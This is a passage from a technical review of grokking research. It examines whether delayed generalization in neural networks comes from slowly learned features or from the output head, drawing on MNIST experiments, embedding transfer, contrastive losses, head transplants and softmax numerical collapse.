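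Accuracy after very long training only partly agrees with this. In the expanded version, networks scored 99.7 percent in base 6, 97.3 percent in base 8 and 92.1 percent in base 9. But they scored only 93.7 percent in base 48, which is also divisible by 6. Large bases have many digits, and a network sees each one less often. Charton and Narayanan also found large differences between bases in their harder task, from 25 percent accuracy in base 3 to 99.7 percent in bases 24 and 32, although 32 is not divisible by 3.

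Carries explain why some versions of the task need more examples, but they don't explain which part of the network is slow to learn from those examples. One could test this by training new decoders on encoders taken from the plateau in both base 6 and base 8, with the same number of integers. This would show whether easier carries make the encoder ready sooner or mainly shorten the time the decoder needs to learn.

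## Image classification: late features or a miscalibrated output head

Networks that learn modular addition or Collatz steps start from symbols that a linear head can barely use, so they must learn most of the features they need. With handwritten digits, even a simple classifier can recognize most examples directly from the pixels. Networks trained on digits normally generalize as they fit the training data, and researchers have had to use unusual training recipes to make them grok. Digits are therefore a useful test of whether delayed generalization comes from the features, the head or the recipe.

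### A recipe for late generalization on digits

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images of the digits 0 to 9, by using only 1,000 of the images, chosen at random, and multiplying all the initial weights by a constant, which was 9 in one set of runs. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, using squared error and weight decay. The network fitted the 1,000 images quickly, and its test accuracy rose much later.

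They explained the delay by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. To see how the norm matters, they trained networks while rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm fixed. Plotted against the norm, the training loss looks like an L: high for small norms, then flat near zero. The test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point near some middle value w_c. A network that starts far above w_c can fit its training images almost where it stands. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm from its initial value w₀, and the network reaches w_c after a time of about

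t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ,

where γ is the strength of the weight decay. Halving γ doubles the delay. The MNIST runs followed this rule for γ between roughly 0.1 and 1, but with weaker weight decay the networks generalized sooner than the formula implies. Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer on modular addition with its norm held at 0.8 times the standard initial value, which nearly eliminated the delay.

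Later work has made the weight norm less convincing as a general explanation. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking in a network whose norm was growing, and Chou and colleagues cite similar growth on MNIST in work by Golechha (2024) with a modified loss. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) found that the norm fell along nearly the same smooth curve with 5,000 training images as with 7,000, although the networks generalized at different times. Liu and colleagues had already found that more data widens the range of norms at which a network generalizes, which weakens this objection. But the norm covers the features and the head together, so measuring it cannot show which of them causes the delay.

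### What larger initial weights change

Large initial weights do not make the initial features less informative. In Chou and colleagues' version of the experiment, the network is

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)),

with every weight matrix multiplied by 6 at the start. Since ReLU(6z) = 6 ReLU(z), the features become 36 times larger and the logits 216 times larger, but each feature vector keeps its direction. With a suitably scaled penalty, a ridge refit would therefore make the same predictions as in a network with standard weights.

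The logits are a bigger problem because they start out large and random, and the network has to cancel these initial values on the training images to reach the targets of 0 and 1. Small relative changes in the weights are enough to do this, but they may not cancel the initial values on other images. Random initial weights similarly spoiled the held-out predictions of Xu and colleagues' linear models.

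### Features that get worse during the plateau

Chou and colleagues trained this network on 1,000 images and measured the features and the head separately. From the start of training until test accuracy began to rise, the accuracy of a linear probe fell and the critical dimension rose, which means the digits became harder to tell apart along random directions in the features. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests the network's head had overfitted. The delay in test accuracy and these warning signs disappeared under more standard training. They therefore call this grokking spurious and attribute it to a miscalibrated head on top of degrading features.

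A falling probe accuracy does not fit either explanation of grokking in its simple form, because the features are most useful near the start and training then damages them. The late-readout explanation also predicts a sub-optimal readout, which Chou and colleagues do not report on MNIST.

Part of the fall in probe accuracy could arise because the probe was fit only briefly, which makes its accuracy sensitive to the size of the features. Multiplying all features by the same number does not change the critical dimension, so its rise is better evidence that the features themselves got worse.

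Weight decay alone also poorly explains the delay in the rerun. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0002, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.0000002. The run made 200,000 passes through 1,000 images in batches of 200, which is a million steps. Over that many steps, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by only 18 percent. Shrinking them from 6 times the standard size to the standard size would take about 9 million steps. Either the network generalized while its weights were still large, or gradient updates from the loss did most of the shrinking.

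### A comparison with a support vector machine

Chou and colleagues support their diagnosis by noting that the network ends at about 80 percent test accuracy, while a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin) easily gets near 98 percent on the same task. They cite no source for the 98 percent and do not say how many images the support vector machine trained on. That score is typical of training on all 60,000 images, and training on only the network's 1,000 would normally give a clearly lower one. The 18-point difference therefore probably reflects both the recipe and the smaller training set. Training a support vector machine on the same 1,000 images would separate the two effects.

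Their standard training run has a similar weakness, because it changes both ingredients of the recipe at once.

| | Run that groks | Standard run |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the initial weights | 6 | 1 |
| Training images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Passes through the data | 200,000 | 1,000 |

The comparison shows that the two changes together remove the delay, but not how much each contributes. Liu and colleagues found that either smaller weights or more images lowered the test error of a network that had fitted its training set, so either change alone may shorten the delay.

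### Does an induced delay count as grokking?

By the usual definition, a delay that depends on the training recipe still counts as grokking. Researchers often choose settings that lengthen the delay, as Power and colleagues did for their division run. In their controls on addition and permutations, Chou and colleagues removed the delay by changing the recipe, yet they count grokking on those tasks as genuine. If a delay that disappears under another recipe is spurious, much of the grokking on algorithmic tasks is spurious too.

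Chou and colleagues' results are a better reason to treat MNIST separately. They found that the features improved somewhat before accuracy rose on the algorithmic tasks but got worse on MNIST. The same test accuracy curve can therefore come from different changes inside the network, so a result on MNIST should not count as evidence about addition without a separate test.

Liu and colleagues themselves called the recipe "a bit artificial". They argued that better features raise accuracy from 95 to 100 percent on MNIST, but from chance to 100 percent on algorithmic tasks. To test how much digit classification depends on the representation, they blended each image with an ideal input in which every pixel was proportional to the correct digit. With all 60,000 training images, neither the training loss nor the test loss depended much on the blend, so the raw pixels were already nearly good enough.

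### Probes at every layer

Fan and colleagues looked for usable features throughout much deeper networks, which had 12 layers and were trained on MNIST with initial weights 8 times the standard size. At each layer, they trained a new linear head on the training images for a fixed number of steps and scored it on the test images. With 2,000 or 5,000 training images, the networks grokked, and the accuracy of the new heads at all layers rose together with the network's own accuracy.

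This supports the feature-change explanation. It also counts against the idea that an early layer already contained a solution and the later layers took longer to make use of it, because a head fitted to that early layer should then have generalized first. The main doubt is again that the head was fitted only briefly, since large initial weights affect the size of the features and this effect compounds over 12 layers. A simple check would be to fit the same kind of head to the raw pixels, where it should score high.

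The rank of the features, which is the number of independent directions in them, fell as test accuracy rose. Unlike variance or distance, the exact rank stays the same under any invertible change of basis, although a numerical estimate of it can change. But rank does not always fall when test accuracy improves. When the 12-layer network was trained on 7,000 images, its test accuracy rose twice, first along with training accuracy and again after the network had fitted its training set. The rank went up during the first rise and down during the second.

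### A kernel that moves before the features improve

Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, compared two kinds of change in networks that grok on image classification tasks. One was the change in the neural tangent kernel, which stays almost constant in lazy training. Chou and colleagues give the measure as

distance = 1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

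where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The distance is zero if the two kernels differ only in overall size. For two images, a kernel with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) treats them as unrelated, and a kernel with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) treats them as identical. The distance between these kernels is 1 − 2/(√2 × 2), or about 0.29.

Zheng and colleagues found that the kernel moved well away from its initial state before test accuracy rose. The networks were therefore not lazy during the plateau, which contradicts a strict version of Kumar and colleagues' theory. Manifold capacity, a measure of the features' geometry, increased rapidly at the same time as test accuracy. It did not change as sharply when generalization was not delayed.

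Learning can change the kernel without making the features more useful. In Chou and colleagues' MNIST run, the features got worse, which would also change the kernel. Changes in the output head can alter the kernel too. Capacity depends only on the features, so its late increase is better evidence that the features changed late, although it shows only that this change coincided with grokking.

The late increase in capacity also differs from Chou and colleagues' results on algorithmic tasks, where the critical dimension fell gradually. It is hard to reconcile with their view that the delay on MNIST does not reflect a genuine improvement in the features. If every layer becomes easier to read and capacity jumps just as accuracy rises, as in Fan's and Zheng's networks, the features are improving at that point. Much of that improvement may be repair of damage from earlier in training, but accuracy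 could still depend on it.

### A bound that depends on both the features and the head

Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in classifier training. The feature vectors for each class move closer to their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and each row of the output head lines up with the mean of its class. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, argue that grokking happens when this collapse occurs long after the network fits its training data.

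Their first theorem limits the test error. Divide all features by the length of the longest feature vector. For images of class c, let v be the average squared distance of their features from the class mean. The head separates class c from a wrong class k by a flat boundary, and m is the distance of the class mean from that boundary, counted as positive on the correct side:

m = mean · (w_c − w_k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖,

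where w_c and w_k are rows of the head. If m is positive, the probability that an image of class c gets a higher score for k than for c is at most

v / (v + m²).

This follows from a standard inequality that bounds how often a quantity with a given variance falls far below its mean. Adding the bounds for all wrong classes and averaging over the true classes gives a bound on the total error.

| Distance of the mean from the boundary, m | Within-class variance, v | Bound for one wrong class |
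|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 80% |
| 0 or negative | Any | 100% |

Changing either the features or the head can lower the bound. With the head fixed and the class mean at m = 0.5, tighter features that reduce v from 0.25 to 0.01 lower the bound from 50 to 3.8 percent. Turning the head so that m grows from 0.05 to 0.5, with the features fixed at v = 0.01, lowers it from 80 to 3.8 percent. Sakamoto and Sato emphasize the variance because they expect reducing it to help whatever the head does, but it helps only if the class mean is already on the correct side of the boundary. Otherwise, the bound stays at 100 percent however small the variance becomes.

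The bound is also very loose. It guarantees 88 percent accuracy on ten digits only if each class mean lies about 8.6 standard deviations from all nine boundaries. One reason is that v includes variation in directions that the head ignores. Stretching the features along such a direction raises v without changing any prediction. A network can therefore generalize well with a large within-class variance, and the theorem does not show that collapse is necessary.

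### When the digits collapse

A second theorem covers training with squared loss, learning rate η and weight decay λ. Under certain assumptions about the network's shape, activation function and initial weights, the training loss becomes small within a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and the within-class variance of the training examples becomes small within a number proportional to 1/(ηλ). With λ = 0.01, the second time scale is 100 times longer. These are upper bounds, so the theorem allows a long delay before the variance collapses but doesn't prove that there must be one.

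Sakamoto and Sato tested the timing on MNIST, using a network with three hidden layers of 200 ReLUs and initial weights 8 times the standard size. Once the network had overfitted, the training images of the digits they compared lay on the correct sides of the boundary. The unseen images were widely scattered, although their mean had shifted towards the correct side. By step 100,000, the training images of each digit had nearly collapsed to a point, the unseen images were less scattered, and test accuracy was 88 percent. The within-class variance of the training images fell as test accuracy rose, rather than when the network fitted its training set. Stronger weight decay made both the fall in variance and the rise in test accuracy happen earlier.

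This timing suggests a change in the features, because the variance measure does not involve the head. The scatter of the unseen images is more ambiguous because Sakamoto and Sato measured it along the direction that the head uses. It could also have shrunk because the head shifted to a less noisy direction. Applying the final head to the features from the overfitted network, after aligning the two checkpoints, would help distinguish a change in the features from a change in the head.

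Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, found a different order on modular arithmetic. In their transformers, the features began to cluster by answer during memorization and clustered much more tightly when the networks generalized. The two results may differ partly because Han and colleagues divide the variance within classes by the squared distance between class means, while Sakamoto and Sato do not. Han and colleagues' measure therefore also falls when the means move apart, which may well happen while a network fits its training data.

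Han and colleagues also discouraged some networks from clustering on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. These networks generalized as well as the others, so tight clusters are not necessary for generalization. They are not sufficient either, since a network could collapse its training images perfectly and still place unseen images in the wrong clusters.

Flatness was more closely tied to the delay in generalization. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Han and colleagues measured flatness for the head's weights, adjusting for the weights' size. In the modular arithmetic runs, the solutions became much flatter only around the time the networks generalized. Training image classifiers to avoid flat solutions delayed their generalization, even in settings where grokking does not normally occur. This is better evidence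 of cause than timing alone, but the flatness measure depends on both the features and the head's weights, so the experiment does not show whether the delay comes from the features or the head.

### Better answers inside networks that memorize wrong labels

Label noise provides a clearer case of an output head that makes poor use of good features. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained image classifiers with 20 to 100 percent of the training labels replaced by random ones, then tested them against the true labels. Except when all labels were random, test accuracy rose early, then fell as the networks memorized the wrong labels. A probe on the best hidden layers usually lost much less accuracy and ended up much more accurate than the network itself.

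For each class, the probe finds the main directions p₁, p₂ and so on in the features of the training images with that label, including the wrongly labelled ones. It assigns a new image with features h to the class with the largest value of

(h·p₁)² + (h·p₂)² + …

The squares make the probe quadratic, so it can separate classes that no linear head can. Suppose the features of one class are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those of another are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Comparing the squares of the two coordinates classifies all four points correctly, but no straight line separates the classes. High accuracy with this probe therefore doesn't show that a linear head like the network's could classify well from the same features.

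Ketha and Ramaswamy addressed this with a linear probe that keeps only one direction per class and scores an image by h·p. It often did better than the quadratic probe, though not in the early layers of ResNet-18, a deeper image network. They then replaced the learned weights in the network's head with these directions and set the biases to zero. Late in training, this raised test accuracy in most of the networks without further training, but often not in ResNet-18. Where accuracy rose, the features supported a much better linear head than the one the network had learned, and the noisy training labels were enough to find it.

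The single directions can survive heavy label noise because the true class remains the largest group under each label. With ten equally common classes and 80 percent of the labels replaced at random, about 28 percent of the images labelled "3" really are threes, while each other digit makes up 8 percent. A head trained to fit every label also has to reproduce the wrong ones, which may be why a logistic regression probe, which is also fitted to the noisy labels, often lost accuracy along with the network. Logistic regression also followed the network closely in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers, when another fitting method did not.

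Some of the hidden ability was present before training. The quadratic probe scored well above chance on untrained networks. In some early layers of ResNet-18 with very noisy labels, the probe scored higher before training than the network itself ever did.

The order of events is also the reverse of grokking. In these networks, the probe and the network improve together at first. The network then loses accuracy, although its features could still support some of what was lost. The head did not later come to use those features, as late readout would require. Ketha and Ramaswamy had to install the better head themselves because ordinary training on the noisy labels did not produce it.

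## Supplying the features in advance

If a network groks late because its features form slowly, it should generalize sooner when it starts with good ones. Researchers have tested this by supplying input embeddings, by adding a loss that directly shapes the features φ(x), and by disturbing φ(x) to see whether the delay grows. The delay usually changes as expected. This shows that poor features can delay generalization, but it doesn't show that the output head could already have used better ones, because the head kept learning in most of these experiments.

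### Embeddings on a line or a circle

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues worked out how training examples can force embeddings into a useful arrangement. Take ordinary addition, without remainders, of the numbers 0 to 5. If the decoder, which receives the sum of two embeddings, fits the training pairs and never gives two different sums the same output, pairs with the same answer must have the same embedding sum. Four such matches are:

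- (0, 4) and (1, 3), so E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃
- (1, 5) and (2, 4), so E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄
- (0, 2) and (1, 1), so E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁
- (2, 4) and (3, 3), so E₂ + E₄ = 2E₃

The only solutions place the six embeddings at equal steps along a line. Seven of the 21 possible pairs therefore fix the whole arrangement.

Even when the embeddings form a perfect line, the decoder still has to learn which answer goes with each embedding sum. None of the seven pairs adds up to 5, so a decoder trained only on them can't learn the answer to (0, 5) or (2, 3), even though those two pairs have the same embedding sum.

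For modular addition, the embeddings form a circle, and the decoder has more to learn because it must ignore the length of their sum. The embeddings of a and b add up to 2cos(π(a − b)/p) times the unit vector at angle π(a + b)/p, so the sums for pairs with the same answer lie on the same line through the origin, but at different distances from the origin. Modulo 5, for example, the sums for (3, 3) and (2, 4) point the same way but have lengths 2 and 0.62.

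Liu and colleagues also varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder separately. With slow embeddings and a fast decoder, their network memorized without generalizing. With fast embeddings and a very slow decoder, it generalized late. Either part can therefore delay generalization in this model.

### Embeddings from a smaller network

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, trained multilayer networks on a quarter of the addition table modulo 113, encoding the numbers in four ways.

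| Encoding | What it tells the network about a number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | Only which number it is | Long delay |
| Embedding from an OpenAI text model | General associations of the number | Long delay |
| Binary digits | Its size | Gradual generalization |
| Sines and cosines at seven frequencies | Its position on seven circles | Generalizes as it fits the training pairs |

The learning rate, weight decay and initial weights were tuned separately for each encoding, so poor settings probably did not cause the differences. Which encodings work well depends on the task, since binary digits did not remove the sharp transition in modular multiplication. The neural tangent kernel changed in a similar way under all four encodings, so a switch from lazy to rich training does not explain why only two of them led to grokking.

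Researchers don't usually know the right encoding in advance. Xu and colleagues therefore train a small network on the same training pairs and copy its embedding table A. The large network starts with the embedding AB, where B is a random matrix, and training then updates both A and B. This nearly eliminated the delay in multilayer networks on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity.

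With an embedding transferred from a small trained network, a two-layer transformer on modular addition reached 95 percent test accuracy 46 epochs (passes through the training data) after it reached 95 percent training accuracy. The gap was 1,119 epochs with GrokFast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient. An eight-layer transformer generalized after roughly 1,000 epochs with the transferred embedding and 10,000 without it. Training took 74 seconds instead of 393, including the time to train the small network.

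However, the small network also has to get through a plateau. Xu and colleagues copied its embeddings at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000, and found that the large network generalized almost perfectly with little delay only if the small one had already grokked. Embeddings from the plateau did not suffice, much like the early encoders in the Collatz transplants. The method therefore moves much of the wait to a network that takes little compute to train.

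The small network does not have to finish learning the task, though. The eight-layer transformer received the small network's embeddings when that network had reached only 30 percent test accuracy. The embeddings may already have been good, with the small network's later layers using them poorly, but the transformer could also have improved them after the transfer.

*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) had earlier reused embeddings across tasks. A network learning to add four numbers stopped at 64 percent accuracy when trained from scratch, but grokked after 3,559 steps when given embeddings learned on two-number addition.

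### One training step on the XOR task

Xu and colleagues also proved that a transferred embedding can remove the delay in a simpler task. In their example, each input has 80,000 entries. The first two are +1 or −1, and the label is their product. The rest are noise of size 0.05. With 400 training examples, an ordinary two-layer network fits them by epoch 5 but doesn't start to generalize until around epoch 80.

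Their small network has only three hidden neurons. The first two entries have four possible combinations, and each neuron learns to detect one of them, so the network cannot exceed 75 percent accuracy. Its embedding replaces the 80,000 entries with three weighted sums, one per neuron. Ignoring noise, a typical result is:

| First two entries | Label | Transferred values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | (0, 0, −2) |
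| (−1, −1) | +1 | (0, 0, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (2, −2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−2, 2, 0) |

All four combinations are distinct, including (1, 1), which no neuron detects because none of its values is positive. The embedding also removes most of the noise. In the original input, the noise vector is about ten times as long as the two informative entries. In the transferred values, the noise is on the order of 0.04 and the signal is 2.

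The theorem concerns a large network that receives these three values as input and whose hidden layer is the only part trained. With enough examples and neurons, and suitable noise and step size, a single gradient step is very likely to fit every training example and make the test error tiny. The proof assumes an embedding of the kind found in the trained small networks, and does not show that training always produces one.

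The output weights are random and never change, so faster learning in the head cannot explain this result. But the transferred values are inputs to the hidden layer that computes φ(x), not φ(x) itself, and they let that layer learn useful features in one step.

### Do learned embeddings cause the delay?

AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, found that adding an embedding layer can make a multilayer network grok. When they fed the numbers a and b directly into a network, its training and validation accuracy rose together on addition modulo 97, but it failed to generalize on multiplication. When they gave each number a learned embedding instead, the network generalized on both tasks, but only after a delay.

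This doesn't show that the embedding layer itself causes the delay, because adding the layer also removes a useful feature. A raw number contains its size, which is very useful for addition because the answer is a + b, minus 97 if the sum is 97 or more. Embeddings start at random, so the network has to learn how the numbers relate. Raw size is much less useful for multiplication, which fits the failure there.

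AlquBoj and colleagues also propose that embeddings learn too slowly. A number's embedding receives a gradient only when that number appears in the current batch, whereas later weights receive one at every step. Raising the embeddings' learning rate to ten times that of the other weights made networks grok sooner on four tasks, and much higher ratios made training unstable. This resembles the balance that Liu and colleagues found between embeddings and decoder. AlquBoj and colleagues' derivation of the ratio is less convincing, because it assumes that a larger gradient means a larger update, but they trained with Adam, which already adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient.

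Networks can also grok without learning embeddings. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), transformers with frozen random embeddings still grokked elementary modular arithmetic, and their unembeddings developed Fourier structure. However, frozen embeddings suppressed grokking in *Tracing the Path to Grokking* and slowed learning in experiments by AlquBoj and colleagues, so the effect of freezing depends on the setup. If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers to embed, random embeddings are almost surely linearly independent, so the next weight matrix can turn them into the sines and cosines that a learned embedding would otherwise provide.

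### Grouping examples by the right or the wrong rule

Howe's experiments act on φ(x) itself. During training on addition modulo 97, he added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of examples in the same group and pushes others apart. Let z be φ(x) after a learned projection to 64 dimensions and rescaling to length 1. The loss for example i is

−average over q of log [ exp(zᵢ·z_q / 0.1) / Σ_a exp(zᵢ·z_a / 0.1) ],

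where q runs over the other examples in its group and a over all other training examples. The loss is low when an example is much more similar to its own group than to the rest.

He compared three groupings: pairs with the same a + b, pairs with the same a − b, and random groups of matching sizes. The strength is the weight of the contrastive loss relative to the ordinary loss. Networks that did not generalize within 50,000 epochs count as 50,000 in the medians.

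| Grouping | Networks that generalized | Median epoch | Fastest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
| Same a + b, strength 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 | 5,100 |
| Same a + b, strength 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 | 2,850 |
| Same a + b, strength 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 | 2,000 |
| Same a − b, all strengths | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
| Random, all strengths | 0 of 20 | Over 50,000 | – |

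The grouping specifies what form the network's features should take. It does not reveal answers for held-out pairs, because the loss uses only training examples. Grouping by a + b also adds no information about the training examples, since their labels already identify which ones share an answer.

The a − b control matters because a network can satisfy the random grouping only by memorizing it. The failure of random groups could therefore mean just that the network had a second table to memorize. Grouping by a − b is wrong for the task but follows a rule, and the network can build it from the same waves. For example,

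cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb),

which differs from the formula for a + b only in one sign. These networks still generalized, but typically about 25 percent later than the same networks without the extra loss. Any learnable grouping is thus not enough for a speedup. This is notable because knowing a − b gives the network information about the numbers that its labels do not contain.

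The correct grouping did not reliably speed up generalization either. At strength 1, a typical network generalized 20 percent sooner than its matched baseline, but two of the ten networks never generalized. At the lower strengths, the typical network generalized later than its baseline. The experiment is good evidence that the content of the grouping matters, but much weaker evidence that a correct grouping generally shortens the delay.

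### Separating better features from smaller weights

The contrastive loss also made the weights two to three times larger, which could have slowed generalization. When Howe held the overall weight norm at 45 while grouping by a + b, all ten networks generalized, at a median of 8.6 times faster than the baseline. However, Howe (2026) found in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* that ordinary training was just as fast at its best weight norm, about 45, so the speedup came from the smaller weights.

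The grouping still helped at larger norms. Each increase of 10 in the norm slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31, but slowed training with the correct grouping by a factor of only 1.22. These estimates come from three networks per norm. Like other results on the overall norm, they do not separate the features from the head.

Two other experiments in Howe's follow-up give better evidence that features cause a speedup. When he used the correct grouping for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten networks generalized, typically 2.7 times sooner than the baseline. When he grouped only mirrored training pairs, such as (5, 9) and (9, 5), all 15 networks generalized, with the same speedup. Mirrored grouping requires no answers, but it does build in the fact that order doesn't matter.

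He also tested groups of pairs whose numbers fall in the same ranges of ten, such as 20–29 for a and 40–49 for b. This rule is learnable, but the waves used for modular addition express it poorly. Only one of 15 networks generalized. A regular grouping can therefore hinder generalization if it requires features unlike those of the solution.

### Mixing features between examples

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to delay grokking by disturbing the features. At each training step, they replaced example i's features zᵢ with

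0.9zᵢ + 0.1zⱼ,

where j is another example in the batch, and kept the label of i. Ten transformers trained this way on addition modulo 97 all grokked, but later than ten ordinary ones. The reported delay is 5,020 steps (p = 0.044), although the two averages, 14,360 and 19,420, differ by 5,060.

That experiment did not control the weight norm. In a separate set of 30 networks, Truong and colleagues mixed the features and also rescaled the weights to match the norm of ordinary training. The 28 that grokked took an average of 8,304 more steps than the baseline (p = 0.00005), so a change in the overall norm probably did not cause the delay.

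They attribute the delay to spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the features' variation is spread across directions. It is 1 if all directions vary equally and 0 if only one varies. It averaged 0.609 when the networks grokked, which for 128 features equals about 19 equally strong directions. They argue that mixing prevents the features from concentrating in a few directions, and that this concentration normally comes before generalization.

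But mixing does not directly prevent concentration. If the two examples are unrelated, the covariance of the mixed features is the original covariance multiplied by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This shrinks the variance in every direction by the same factor, so the spectral entropy stays the same. Any change in entropy must come from how mixing alters training. Concentrated features are also not enough for generalization. In a multilayer network, the entropy fell to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

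The intervention also affects the head, whose gradient for each example now contains another example's features. Each example's features also receive part of the gradient for another example's label. The longer delay could come from slower feature learning or from a head that learns more slowly.

### Supplying the head instead

The matching experiment gives untrained features a head that already suits the task. If the delay stayed the same, slow learning in the head could not be its main cause. Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, ran a version of this experiment with one-layer transformers. He trained donor networks on a + b modulo 113, moved some of their parts into new networks that had to learn 2a + b, and let all parts continue training. He rescaled each transplanted part to the size of the random weights it replaced.

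| Parts from the donor | Average steps to confirmed generalization | Networks that got there within 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27,950 | 2 of 12 |
| Attention and hidden layer | 30,000 | 0 of 12 |
| Embeddings | 4,221 | 12 of 12 |
| Head | 2,596 | 12 of 12 |
| Embeddings, attention and hidden layer | 1,354 | 12 of 12 |
| Everything | 1,058 | 12 of 12 |

Confirmation required at least 90 percent validation accuracy at 21 checks, 50 steps apart, so each figure includes about 1,000 steps of waiting for confirmation. Networks that never met this requirement count as 30,000 steps.

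Supplying only a trained head gave a larger speedup than supplying only trained embeddings. This is not clear support for the late-readout explanation, because the features were random when training began and could not have contained a finished solution. A good head can also speed up feature learning. The gradient to the features is Wᵀe, a combination of the head's rows. If those rows contain waves at a few frequencies, training pushes the features towards the same waves from the first step. A speedup from supplying either part therefore does not show that the other was ready.

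The row with every donor part except the head is more informative. Those networks had trained features and a random head, and needed only about 350 steps before the waiting period began. In that time, the head learned to use the features, and the features adapted from a + b to 2a + b. So a random head can learn quickly once it has good features. But on an ordinary plateau, the head has already memorized the training pairs and may take longer to change than a random one.

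The size of the transplanted weights also matters. Without rescaling, networks with donor embeddings took 18,033 steps instead of 4,221. The result for the head may depend on the network's depth as well. In two-layer transformers, transferring everything except the donor's embeddings lowered average accuracy over the first 5,000 steps by 89.5 percentage points compared with a full transfer.

A stricter experiment would use a single task. As in a checkpoint swap, it would put an aligned late head on plateau features, but it would then freeze that head and keep training the features. If held-out accuracy rose only during this further training, refitting heads along the way would show when the features became good enough.

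## Failures located in the output layer: stalled training and a later collapse

Most of the experiments so far looked for a solution that the output head had not yet learned to use. The output layer can also fail for a numerical reason. After a network has fitted its training examples, its logits can grow until rounding errors stop it from learning or destroy what it has learned. In some transformers that had already grokked, these errors damaged the output head, so those transformers show what results refits and checkpoint swaps give when the head is at fault.

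### How growing logits stall training

Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes no prediction. It can do this by scaling up all its weights or only those of the head W. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that this scaling delays grokking. In their networks, the updates to the output layer soon pointed in almost the same direction as the layer's weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

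Larger logits also weaken the training signal. The gradients for both the head and the features contain the error e, the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. As the margin grows, e shrinks exponentially, so both parts learn more slowly. The optimizer Adam compensates by taking larger steps relative to the gradient, but it cannot restore a gradient that the computer has rounded to exactly zero.

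Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with three possible answers, where the right one has a logit of 9 and the others have −9. Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all three, then adds up the exponentials:

1 + e⁻¹⁸ + e⁻¹⁸ ≈ 1.00000003.

Float32, the number format in most of these experiments, rounds this sum to 1 because the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.00000012. The right answer then gets a probability of exactly 1, and the loss is zero.

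| Gradient with respect to the logits | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.00000003 | 0.000000015 | 0 |
| Float32 | 0 | 0.000000015 | 0.00000003 |

The gradients for the wrong answers stay nonzero because the software computes them without adding a tiny number to 1. With logits of 8, −8 and −8, the sum is about 1.00000023, which float32 can still distinguish from 1. Prieto and colleagues call the disappearance of the right answer's gradient "softmax collapse".

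### Remedies for the rounding error and the delay

Prieto and colleagues trained multilayer networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped improving when softmax collapse set in. Collapse came earlier in float32 than in the more precise float64. When the networks trained on only 40 percent of the pairs, it came before test accuracy had improved at all.

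The researchers also induced the collapse in a network that was generalizing, by multiplying the right answer's logit by zero from epoch 6,000. The network's accuracy then stopped improving. This intervention only approximates the rounding error, because it also changes the gradients for the wrong answers.

Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly:

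s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

StableMax maps logits of 9, −9 and −9 to 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The right answer then gets a probability of 0.98 and the loss is 0.02, which leaves a usable gradient. With StableMax, networks that had been stuck at chance grokked without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. They still generalized late, because larger logits continue to lower this loss.

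The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the current weights θ:

g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ.

For weights (3, 4) and gradient (2, 1), ⊥Grad changes the gradient to (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the weights. Training with ⊥Grad nearly eliminated the delay in generalization. In one experiment, test accuracy reached 100 percent within 400 steps, and in another, ⊥Grad generalized sooner than the best setting of weight decay. So in these networks, rounding errors explain why grokking sometimes never happened, while the growth of the logits better explains why it came late.

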